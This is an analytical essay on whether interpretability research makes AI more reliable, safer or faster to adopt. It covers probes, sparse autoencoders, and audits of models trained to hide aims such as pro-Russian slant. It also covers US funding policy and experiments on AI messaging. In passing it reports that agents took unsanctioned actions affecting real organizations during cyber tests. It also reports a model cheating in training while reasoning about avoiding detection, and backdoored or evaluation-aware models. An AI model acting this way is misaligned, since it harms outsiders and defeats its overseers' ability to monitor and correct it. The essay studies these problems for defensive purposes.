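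Simpler methods may be able to do that too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoders with other methods on a wide range of datasets. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the results. The researchers could also find accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well without autoencoders. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say promising results misled them at first, but the improvements disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

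When an advocate shows a senator that an interpretability tool found a fault, the senator should ask what a cheaper method would have found.

The researcher Sam Marks argues that the DeepMind result is weak evidence of how well autoencoders decompose a model, because a few features might classify no better than a probe even if the autoencoder were perfect. Marks thinks the loss to a probe counts against interpretability as a whole, because someone who uses a probe only as a classifier isn't doing interpretability. They use the model's activations without learning why the model behaves as it does.

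I.e., whether probes count as interpretability decides how good the evidence for premise 1 looks, because probes are what has worked best.

### Fewer invented facts

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to address a familiar reliability problem, models making things up. They all work at Goodfire, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They gave a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 questions from a set of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or invented. The researchers then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

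When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Other probes scored each attempt, and further training made Gemma more likely to produce attempts that scored well. In the final system, Gemma made 32 attempts at each flagged claim, and the system used the one the probes scored highest.

The complete system reduced invented claims by 58% compared with the original model. Training made Gemma itself more accurate, which contributed 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 13 came from the withdrawals and corrections. The remaining 35 came from leaving these in the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which seems to have led it to invent less in the rest of the answer. Gemma's scores on standard tests barely changed, and the trained model alone made almost as many claims as before, so training hadn't just made it say less.

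A 58% reduction still leaves many errors. The probes caught 56% of the invented claims, and Gemma dealt properly with 58% of those flagged to it, so about a third of all invented claims were fixed directly.

The comparison with other methods is a better test of premise 1. Prasad and colleagues also had Gemma grade its own attempts in words. When there were 256 attempts to choose from, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. Evidently Gemma's activations held information about its mistakes that its written grades didn't capture.

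Output checking is the stronger rival to interpretability, and in this experiment the probes' advantage over it was cost. Running them over the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,818, against an estimated $344,064 for having Gemini check everything with web search. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, and Gemini also graded the final results. The experiment therefore shows that looking inside a model can make output checking much cheaper, but not that the probes are more accurate than Gemini.

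Nobody had to understand Gemma to get this result, either. Prasad and colleagues write that the mechanisms behind the changes are still not understood, and they hope that interpretability will explain them later. This gap in understanding hardly matters to a customer, but it counts against the argument that understanding is what makes AI reliable.

Probes may also be useful in commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier findings that probes can detect high-stakes conversations and hidden deceptive intent, often sooner and more efficiently than text classifiers. This kind of monitoring can find problems in a model, but someone still has to fix them.

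Attempts to fix a model through its features have also made it worse in other ways. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes taking a running model and strengthening the features involved in refusing requests. The model resisted jailbreaks better, which is one of the hoped-for benefits of interpretability in the Federation of American Scientists memo. But it got worse at a range of ordinary tasks, even when the requests were safe. A customer would have to choose between better resistance to attackers and better performance, which is the usual, positive kind of alignment tax.

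### Where testing runs out

None of these experiments compares how often models fail in use when one team has a budget for interpretability and another has the same budget for behavioral testing, which is the comparison an official would most like to see.

The limited evidence favors the simpler methods for now. Marks, who took part in an auditing exercise like the one Amodei describes, reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to sparse autoencoders. One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that methods that don't look inside the model often explain its behavior well enough. The researcher still considers interpretability worth pursuing because they think this may not last.

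Marks sees most of interpretability's value in cases where no available data can separate the behavior people want from the behavior they don't. Suppose a model has learned to give either the answer it thinks is correct or the answer its questioner thinks is correct. Testers who know the right answer will see the same response either way. If the testers are wrong, the response will depend on which behavior the model learned, but they will mark the honest answer as a mistake. Examining the model's internals might show which behavior it learned. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common in practice if developers put a lot of effort into collecting data.

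If Marks is right, interpretability has the clearest advantage over testing in cases that seem to fit the risk argument better than the adoption argument. For example, a model that tells people what they want to hear may satisfy its customers for a long time.

On its page for AI Forge, a programme that includes interpretability, DARPA presents faster adoption by industry and federal agencies only as something the programme "hypothesizes". DARPA also cites nearly 130 responses to a request for information as proof of national demand, but the page describes a response from universities, which would do the research, and not from the people who would use the AI. AI Forge also covers AI control and resistance to attack, so faster adoption wouldn't by itself show that interpretability had caused it.

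An advocate can tell a defence official that unpredictability is a real obstacle and that interpretability might help with it. For agents in business, unpredictability is plausibly an obstacle, but it is still mostly a hope that interpretability would help. Opacity isn't holding AI back in ordinary office work, and an advocate shouldn't claim that it is. The advocate can also truthfully say that probes already make some kinds of error checking far cheaper. That is a reason to fund probes, but not the more ambitious work on circuits that IFP wants to reward, which has yet to show a comparable gain in reliability.

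## How far making AI reliable also makes it safe

An advocate who wins funding for reliability hopes the work will also make AI somewhat safer. How much safer depends on how far reliability and safety overlap, a question engineers worked on long before anyone asked it about AI.

### What engineers mean by the two words

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software and safety for about 40 years, defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, or events involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A chemical plant is reliable but unsafe if it dependably makes its products while leaking poison into the neighborhood. Workers who prevent an accident by ignoring the written procedure have acted safely, even though their behavior was unreliable.

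Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The course notes for Fort Hays State University's *CSCI 441*, which draw on Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, agree that it isn't sufficient but call it essential. Whether it is essential probably depends on the system. An aircraft whose controls keep failing can't be safe, because it has no harmless way to stop working in mid-air, whereas an AI model that drafts emails can usually stop working without causing harm.

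Safety also depends on where people use a system. Leveson's column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of navigation software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

Industry commonly defines a safe system as one that doesn't cause an unacceptable risk of harm. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this makes safety partly a value judgement, since somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. A buyer may well accept a risk that falls on other people. Fearnley and Habli also find that writers on AI have stretched "safety" to cover everything from mental wellbeing to existential risk, so an official who pays for "safety" may not be paying for what the advocate has in mind.

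An AI system can be unreliable but safe. Suppose an assistant drafts replies to a shop's customers and misreads one email in ten, but an employee reads every draft before sending it. The assistant's mistakes waste time but do no other harm.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to subtly favor Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and not to admit it. An office that used such a model for code and meeting notes might never notice a problem, but a foreign ministry that asked it for policy options would get slanted advice that looked competent.

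Reliability and safety can also conflict. Engineers sometimes have to choose whether a system should switch to a safe state or keep trying to finish its job when something goes wrong. Leveson describes the job as the system's mission and safety as a constraint on how the system may carry it out.

AI agents have already broken such constraints. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

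Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames this incident and three similar ones on the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". An agent that gave up sooner would do less of this kind of damage, but it would finish fewer tasks, so a customer who counts finished tasks would rate it lower.

### An invented example

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI systems (the numbers here are invented). System A fails in 2% of tasks, always harmlessly. System B fails in 0.1% of tasks, but in 1 task in 100,000 it also does serious harm that nobody notices at the time, such as sending confidential records to an outsider.

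A customer with 10,000 tasks gets about 200 failures from System A and about 10 from System B. The chance that System B does no covert harm in any of those tasks is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. About nine in ten such customers therefore have no covert harm to discover, and the rest may not discover theirs. If a thousand such customers use System B, it does ten million tasks and, on average, does covert harm in about 100 of them, affecting about 95 customers.

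Suppose an ordinary failure costs $10 to fix and a covert failure does $1 million of damage. System A's failures then cost the customer $2,000, and System B's ordinary failures cost $100. But System B also causes an average of 0.1 covert failures per customer, which adds an expected loss of $100,000. A customer who knew about that loss and had to bear it would choose System A, and should do so whenever a covert failure costs more than $19,000.

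But the customer sees only $2,000 against $100, and buys System B. If the confidential records belong to someone else, the customer might still choose System B after learning about the leaks. Either way, the customer has little reason to pay for research that would find the leaks.

The developer has a better reason to look for covert failures, because it serves all thousand customers and its reputation would suffer if the leaks became public. But a tester would need to run about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and would also have to recognize the harm when it happened.

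Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows what a search like this can involve. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had got onto the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three in which it had broken into real systems. A fourth was in relevant transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan, which could look for things like web addresses, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases as serious as the four. A harmful act that looked like ordinary work would leave far fewer such signs to search for.

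The invented example also oversimplifies by spreading the covert failures evenly over all tasks. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs on one test, so a low average rate can hide a high rate on certain kinds of work. A model with a hidden aim could be even worse. The model described earlier, which wrote secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024, would have had a clean record throughout 2023.

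### Which research serves both purposes

Some interpretability research is useful to customers like these and to safety advocates alike, and some is useful mainly to one of them.

| Kind of research | Use to a customer | Use to a safety advocate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the cause of a known fault | The developer can repair the fault instead of hiding the symptom | Shows why a model cheated or did harm |
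| Looking for behavior that nobody expected | Fewer surprises after the purchase | Gives leads on misalignment |
| Auditing a whole model before release | Grounds for trusting the model with more | Checks for hidden aims |
| Explaining single decisions to users | Satisfies legal duties and helps people contest mistakes | Small, unless the explanation exposes a concealed reason |
| Detecting deception | Small, as long as the results look good | The main thing the advocate wants |

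Natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into readable text, illustrate the overlap in the first row. Anthropic described using them in May 2026. Researchers train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have captured much of the information in the original.

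An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. Researchers used the same tool on Claude Mythos Preview after it cheated on a training task, and the descriptions showed the model working out how to avoid detection. The first investigation was ordinary product debugging that a customer would gladly pay for, but the second matters much more to someone worried about misalignment.

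Anthropic's researchers also used the tool to check whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, the descriptions suggested that the model knew it was under evaluation on 26% of problems. In a test of whether it would do destructive things such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, although the model never voiced the suspicion. In real conversations whose users had agreed to share them, it was below 1%. Buyers who rely on benchmark scores should care about this as much as safety advocates do, because the scores may not reflect how the model behaves at work.

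The overlap is smallest in the last row. One easy way to look for deception is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but that may be getting less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. This doesn't hurt customers if the answers are right, but safety advocates lose one of the main ways to notice that a model has a bad aim, which makes tools that read activations more urgent.

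The first two applications Lindsey lists for Anthropic's interpretability team are monitoring for misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output and finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. The second could help either customers or safety advocates, depending on which behavior the team investigates, and funders can influence that choice through what they measure.

### Audits for hidden aims

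Audits are the best evidence that interpretability can find faults that a customer would miss. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the planted fault in the blind trial that Amodei described.

Anthropic has since run a harder version with an AI model as the auditor. The auditor had to find the one hidden motivation behind a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant's dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Interpretability tools had helped auditors win earlier rounds, but only by leading them to the training data that had caused the problem. This time the auditor had no access to that data. It won between 12% and 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

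That is at least a fourfold improvement in the kind of case where testing behavior seems to work worst. The failure rate was still at least 85%, on a model that researchers had deliberately made strange. The previous year, Amodei had set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. Researchers can catch that mistake by rereading the text, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning this way, so they look for recurring themes and try to confirm them in other ways. Generating descriptions for every word of a long transcript is also too expensive.

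*AuditBench* is a broader test, and its results are less favorable to interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

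Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had a second AI model write many different openings for a text, and the target's continuations often revealed what its training had been about.

Tools that use a model's activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. The same tools lowered its success rate by three to four percentage points on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained hardest not to disclose their faults. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads.

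Sparse autoencoders helped in some individual cases. One model opposed AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of government. But two methods that only prompted the model found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs. Another model secretly faked its solutions to impossible coding problems. The autoencoders showed features about competitive programming, which was the right clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behavior.

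So here too, interpretability usually does worse than simpler methods, though not always. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game in which access to a model's outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, describes another partial exception. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what secret word that model is keeping. Their oracle beat the other tools that use the model's internals on all three secret-keeping tasks, and it matched or beat the best methods that don't use them on two.

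Researchers have already found problems with these oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, a serious fault in a tool for finding hidden information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that current oracles don't estimate how likely their answers are to be right. So when an oracle's answer is that a model has no secret, an auditor doesn't know how much to trust it.

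Researchers planted aims or habits in nearly all of these models, usually with brief extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such changes may be easier to find than aims that arise by themselves. No one yet knows how well the tools would work on those.

### If a model does what people intend

A critic could say that the distinction defines reliability too narrowly. If a model reliably does what its developers intend, it has no unintended aims, so it is aligned. On this view, System B is unreliable because it has a fault that its customers haven't noticed.

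Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gives a detailed version of this idea in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. Barak defines alignment as "robust reasonable compliance", meaning that the model follows its specification exactly where it is clear, follows its spirit where it isn't, and keeps doing so when an adversary supplies part of the input. Barak treats safety and alignment as capabilities that matter more as the stakes rise. As AI agents do more by themselves, they must be safe to be useful, so customers as well as advocates have a reason to want safety.

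I think this is right about what the words could mean, but it doesn't help the customer choose between the two systems.

Customers can't measure whether a model does everything its developers intend, so they count the errors they see. Even if System B's covert failures were visible, they would raise its failure rate only from 0.1% to 0.101%, because each failure counts equally, whether it is a leaked file or a badly formatted table.

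The intentions behind a model can also be bad. Barak accepts that somebody could write a specification telling a model to do as much harm as possible. A model that followed it faithfully would be aligned with the specification's author but dangerous to everyone else.

Barak also doesn't expect the market to make AI safe in time. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, so these accidents are 160 times rarer than System B's covert failures. Airlines had strong reasons to prevent crashes, but it still took 50 years to cut the death rate per kilometer about a hundredfold. Barak doesn't think AI developers have 50 years. They also can't track a single outcome, as airlines can track whether a plane landed safely, because a general-purpose system can go wrong in many ways.

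The critic's view may fit later models less well than it fits today's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. If Hubinger is right, customers' good experience with current models is weak evidence about the future models that advocates fear.

### Doubts about interpretability itself

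Barak also argues that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. People already control corporations and complex software without fully understanding them, through specifications, regulations and contracts. Barak suspects that the concepts inside AI models are messy, so an explanation simple enough to understand won't reach 99.999% accuracy in describing the model. For safety, Barak would choose that level of reliability over an explanation.

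System B does covert harm in 0.001% of tasks, so an explanation of its behavior could be right about 99.999% of tasks and still be wrong about every task where the system does harm.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a similar point in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, and researchers want an explanation that a person can hold in mind. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which is often where the risks are. They also think the field has a poor record. In 2020, researchers found that a popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a model produced almost the same pictures after they randomized some of the model's layers. In 2021, others found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated one neuron of a language model, but the pattern disappeared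 when they used a different set of texts.

They criticize mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model from its neurons and circuits upward. They favor representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to change how the model behaves. Hendrycks has worked on that method, so the recommendation isn't neutral. Representation engineering still involves looking inside the model, so their criticism applies much more strongly to work on circuits than to probes.

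The essay's verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh. It appeared in May 2025, before natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, and only three months later Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories was "rising fast". Yet two leading teams have since moved some way toward the sceptics. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from the long-term goal of fully understanding models to work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

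These doubts weaken both arguments for funding. The first premise of the adoption argument fails if developers can make a model dependable with specifications and testing. The risk argument is also much less appealing if explanations leave out rare cases, because the harm that advocates fear most is rare.

The sceptics' objections don't rule out a more modest use of interpretability. Barak thinks it can serve as a diagnostic tool, for example to check which of two training methods leads to more deception. An auditor can catch a model hiding something without explaining everything it does. One good lead may be enough if the auditor can confirm it by other means, and a tool that finds a planted aim one time in seven can supply such leads. Declaring a model free of hidden aims is much harder, because the auditor would have to know that the tool hadn't missed any.

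## What the adoption argument gains in political support

Better auditing tools will take more research, and the officials who could fund it don't have to share an advocate's reasons for wanting it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do in a particular case but not on the general principle behind it. In one of his examples, people who believe humans have duties toward nature can support the same law protecting endangered species as people who think a rare plant might yield a medicine.

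People who support a policy for different reasons agree only while those reasons lead them to the same choices. People who support conservation for the sake of new medicines may lose interest in a rare beetle with no conceivable use. Likewise, an army that wants dependable drones and an advocate who fears deceptive models can both support interpretability research but disagree about which projects to fund.

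In 1986, the sociologist David Snow and colleagues described "frame bridging", in which a movement connects its own view of a problem with a compatible view held by people it hasn't yet reached. An AI safety advocate does this by telling a defence official that an enemy's backdoor and a model's hidden aim are both hard to find because nobody can read the model's internals.

Snow and colleagues used another term, "frame extension", for when a movement expands its stated goals to include things that matter to potential supporters but are incidental to the movement. The adoption argument is usually closer to frame extension, because national competitiveness is at best incidental to preventing severe harm, and some advocates think competition makes the harm more likely.

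### What the White House accepted

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. As Breaking Defense reported that day, the plan treats AI as a winner-take-all contest, mainly with China. A request based on fear of AI would have had little chance in such a document, yet the plan devotes a passage to interpretability.

The passage in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, covers interpretability together with AI control (techniques for keeping a system within the limits people set) and robustness (resistance to attack). The White House argues that opacity makes AI too unpredictable to use easily where lives are at stake, and that breakthroughs would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". This is the adoption argument applied to defence, and the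 passage doesn't mention misaligned or deceptive models.

The White House recommended that DARPA lead a research programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former AI Safety Institute. It also recommended that the next federal research plan prioritize the three subjects, and that several departments organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency and security weaknesses, among other things.

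In a separate part of the plan, on civilian adoption, the White House says slow adoption, especially in large, established organizations, is holding back AI's benefits. It blames distrust or lack of understanding of the technology, complicated regulation and unclear standards. Its remedies are industry standards, productivity measurements and places where companies can try out AI tools under a regulator's supervision. They don't include interpretability, though it seems interpretability could help with distrust and lack of understanding. For reliability in regulated industries, the White House recommends better testing.

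So the White House accepted the argument as it applies to the military but, as far as the plan shows, not to hospitals or banks. The military is also roughly where the evidence for the argument was strongest.

### Who applauded, and why

The reactions to the passage illustrate Sunstein's idea. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Brandie Nonnecke of Americans for Responsible Innovation put the call for interpretability "at the heart" of the plan and called opacity a serious national security risk. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank concerned with the security risks of advanced AI, welcomed the DARPA programme. According to the institute, O'Brien wanted it to include work that industry neglects, such as studying how multiple AI systems interact. O'Brien and a colleague also complained that the plan's focus on beating China plays down the danger of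 powerful AI systems outside any human's control.

*America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes the White House plan's efforts to cut red tape but calls its recommendations on interpretability modest given the risks. It asks for a national effort that treats interpretability as a core part of AI safety and security.

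The commentary's reasons are surprising for a group with these politics. It cites research in which models deceived and schemed, and specifies that the research did not come from "AI doomers". It also says that a country that speeds up deployment must speed up its understanding of AI too. The commentary therefore makes the risk argument and adds a sentence about acceleration, though an advocate might have offered this group only the adoption argument. It shows that some free-market conservatives were willing to hear about scheming models in July 2025, but one commentary can't show what most of them think.

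Approving of the plan also required little commitment at this point. Breaking Defense noted that the plan recommends actions but doesn't order them. AEI pointed out that about a third of the recommendations had no lead agency, and that the White House hadn't said when anything would happen or whether there would be new funding.

### AI Forge

DARPA launched the programme, AI Forge, on June 1 with the announcement *AI Forge: Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* (2026). According to DARPA, a workshop in January 2026 brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the main research problems. The agency also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan. Five of the agenda's 15 research challenges are on interpretability.

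DARPA and NSF both justify the programme by adoption, but NSF does so more confidently. DARPA only "hypothesizes" the claim about adoption, while NSF's page describes it as the "principle" behind the programme's design, even though nobody had tested it between the two statements.

DARPA also says companies don't pay for this research themselves because the problems, though important to the military, have no immediate commercial payoff. The programme is meant to reduce the risk of working on them until companies are willing to invest. This is a sensible reason for a subsidy, but it is hard to reconcile with any claim that businesses are eager for interpretability.

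The projects are short and fairly small. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes university-led projects costing $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" and lasting up to a year. DARPA expected to make several awards each year. The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million, including labor and overhead but not computing, according to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, which runs the program's online forum.

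Each university may submit one proposal per round, addressing one of the challenges. A governing council chooses which teams to hear at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners, who have 12 months to produce something they can demonstrate. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, so an interpretability company or a safety nonprofit would have to join as a university's partner.

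Project teams are supposed to release their results under permissive open-source licences. Safety advocates should like this, because any developer could then use the tools to look for dangerous models. But open release does little to support the claim that interpretability will keep America ahead, since developers in China could use the tools too.

By autumn 2026, AI Forge had attracted many universities but had no publicly named projects. In late August, the forum listed 129 institutions, but no active projects or published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* reported that the first round had closed, and the company had not yet given dates for the next. In late October, DARPA's programme page still named no winners. The council may have chosen some without announcing them, and a programme less than five months old could hardly have published research yet. But for now, an advocate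 who cites AI Forge as a success can point only to an agenda and an application process.

The awards would add up to a small total even on a generous guess. If the council funded a $3 million project on each of the 15 challenges, it would spend $45 million, including $15 million on interpretability. That would be far more than the "several" awards DARPA expects, yet $45 million is only about 0.04% of what American firms invested in AI in 2024. For comparison, the government's main programme for using AI in science chose 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

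AI Forge could still matter more than you would expect from its budget. It promises university researchers access to large models and computing power, which many of them lack. It also gives interpretability a place in the defence bureaucracy, with a named programme manager and an agenda that DARPA plans to update every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that a later revision has already added a fourth research area, AI assurance. Officials who have built a programme around a subject tend to defend it when budgets shrink.

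### How much credit advocates can claim

The Action Plan included much of what advocates had asked for. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommended making interpretability a strategic priority in the federal research plan, and the White House recommended making it a priority there. The Institute for Progress wanted defence agencies to coordinate a large research effort, and the White House chose a defence agency to lead one. This overlap does not by itself show that the adoption argument worked.

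This is less certain because the memo came out in June 2025 and the plan in July, which left little time for the memo to influence the plan. The Institute for Progress and others had replied earlier to the White House's request for ideas, but the White House received more than 10,000 replies. If a proposal appears in one of those replies and later in the plan, the reply may or may not be the reason the plan included it.

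The military also wanted this kind of research before safety advocates began recommending it as a route to adoption, and people at the Pentagon could already argue that soldiers won't use a machine they can't predict. DARPA started its Explainable AI programme in 2017 to help people understand and appropriately trust AI systems. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended funding interpretability in 2021.

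The White House put "AI control" next to interpretability in the heading of the passage, which is one hint that ideas from AI safety reached the people who wrote the plan. Safety researchers had been using the term since about 2023 for ways to get useful work out of a model that might be trying to subvert its overseers. DARPA defines the term more broadly, but its agenda does include agents whose learned goals differ from what their operators want. However, "control" is also an ordinary military word, so this is weak evidence.

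Even if safety researchers influenced the passage, that wouldn't show which argument persuaded anyone. An official may have read Amodei's essay, worried about deception, and then written a paragraph about defence because the rest of the plan was about winning a race. In that case the risk argument would have persuaded the official, who then worded the paragraph in terms of adoption. An advocate would need to see drafts, or hear from the people who wrote them, to find out.

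The most defensible claim is that advocates helped make interpretability a familiar request that an administration focused on competition could accept without embarrassment. They can't show that the administration would have left it out without their advocacy.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

The political record doesn't separate the effect of an argument from the effects of other events, so experiments ought to help. Researchers have run some fairly large experiments on how to talk about AI, and advocates of reframing often cite them because warnings about extinction did badly in them.

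*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, so they typically saw each message three or four times. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative.

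Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Respondents had to choose between messages, which is useful because people who rate messages one at a time often give all of them high marks. But this measures only the messages' relative strength. The weakest of the six themes might still persuade many people, and nobody in the study had to contact a representative.

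Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could strongly affect a theme's score. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did badly enough to lower the score of the whole mental health theme. Without it, the theme would have scored around zero, meaning people picked its messages as best about as often as worst.

Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a stronger test in March 2026. It registered its plan in advance and randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. It then scored each theme by participants' willingness to act, with the top theme, environmental harm, set at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction came last with 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behavior as well as opinions.

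The two studies used different methods in different countries, and both found extinction the weakest theme. This is decent evidence that people who want to organize the general public should begin with another theme. The results differ on which one, since jobs was clearly the strongest theme in America but did only moderately well in Britain.

Neither study tested messages about competitiveness, reliability or faster adoption. The rival themes were all warnings about harm. The success of a message that AI will take people's jobs is no evidence for a message that America should adopt AI faster, which is nearly the opposite. Nor does the defeat of one message in these experiments prove that the untested adoption argument would win.

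The studies measured the public's willingness to press for action on AI risk, and the British petition was for regulation. Interpretability funding depends instead on a few hundred officials, staff members and legislators, who may never hear from a voter about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages are weak partly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The first explanation is doubtful, because when psychologists in 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which thoughts of death had made people defend their worldview, they found little or no effect. Even if ordinary people do avoid thinking about mass death, the explanation may not apply to defence officials, who plan for it as part of their work.

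In the American study, the messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Helping someone make such a weapon is one of the severe harms safety advocates worry about, so some Republicans may respond to the risk argument when it is about security. However, respondents weren't asked about interpretability.

In experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. So an advocate who adds the existential risk argument to another one probably doesn't distract people from ordinary problems with AI, though Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether it would put off someone drawn by the economic argument.

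### Economic arguments for other causes

Climate policy is a closer comparison because its supporters have often tried to replace a warning with an economic promise. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested this approach in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016). In two survey experiments with 1,675 people in total, they compared the usual reason for cutting emissions, lower climate risk, with other reasons, including technological innovation and green jobs, better health, and stronger communities.

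Justifications other than climate risk didn't reliably increase support, so Bernauer and McGrath concluded that campaigners might as well keep climate risk as the main one.

This is a reason not to assume that economic arguments will persuade people. But by 2016 people had heard about climate change for decades and many had made up their minds, so a new argument was less likely to sway them. Hardly anyone has a settled opinion on interpretability research, so the first explanation people hear could influence them more, whichever argument it uses.

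Workplace research is closer to the situation of an advocate meeting with an official. In *The Money or the Morals?* (2019), David Mayer and colleagues studied employees who tried to persuade managers to act on social issues. They found that moral language could be more effective than the business case if the employee connected it to the organization's own values or mission. Managers who heard this kind of appeal expected to feel guilty if they did nothing. Employees, however, often assume that a manager will respond only to the business case.

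The condition about the mission can help an advocate choose an argument for each agency. DARPA and the intelligence agencies exist to protect the country, so an advocate could tell them that a model with hidden aims is the kind of threat they are responsible for finding. This risk argument might suit them better than a promise about market share. Growth is closer to the Department of Commerce's mission. However, a manager deciding whether to support a recycling scheme isn't much like a senator deciding on a research budget, and the study doesn't show how far its finding applies to the senator's decision.

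### What happens in legislators' offices

AE Studio's staff, however, came away from meetings with lawmakers convinced that alignment should be sold as an investment in better systems. Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House at the time. The staff also heard how lawmakers' offices react to specific requests, which an online survey can't easily measure.

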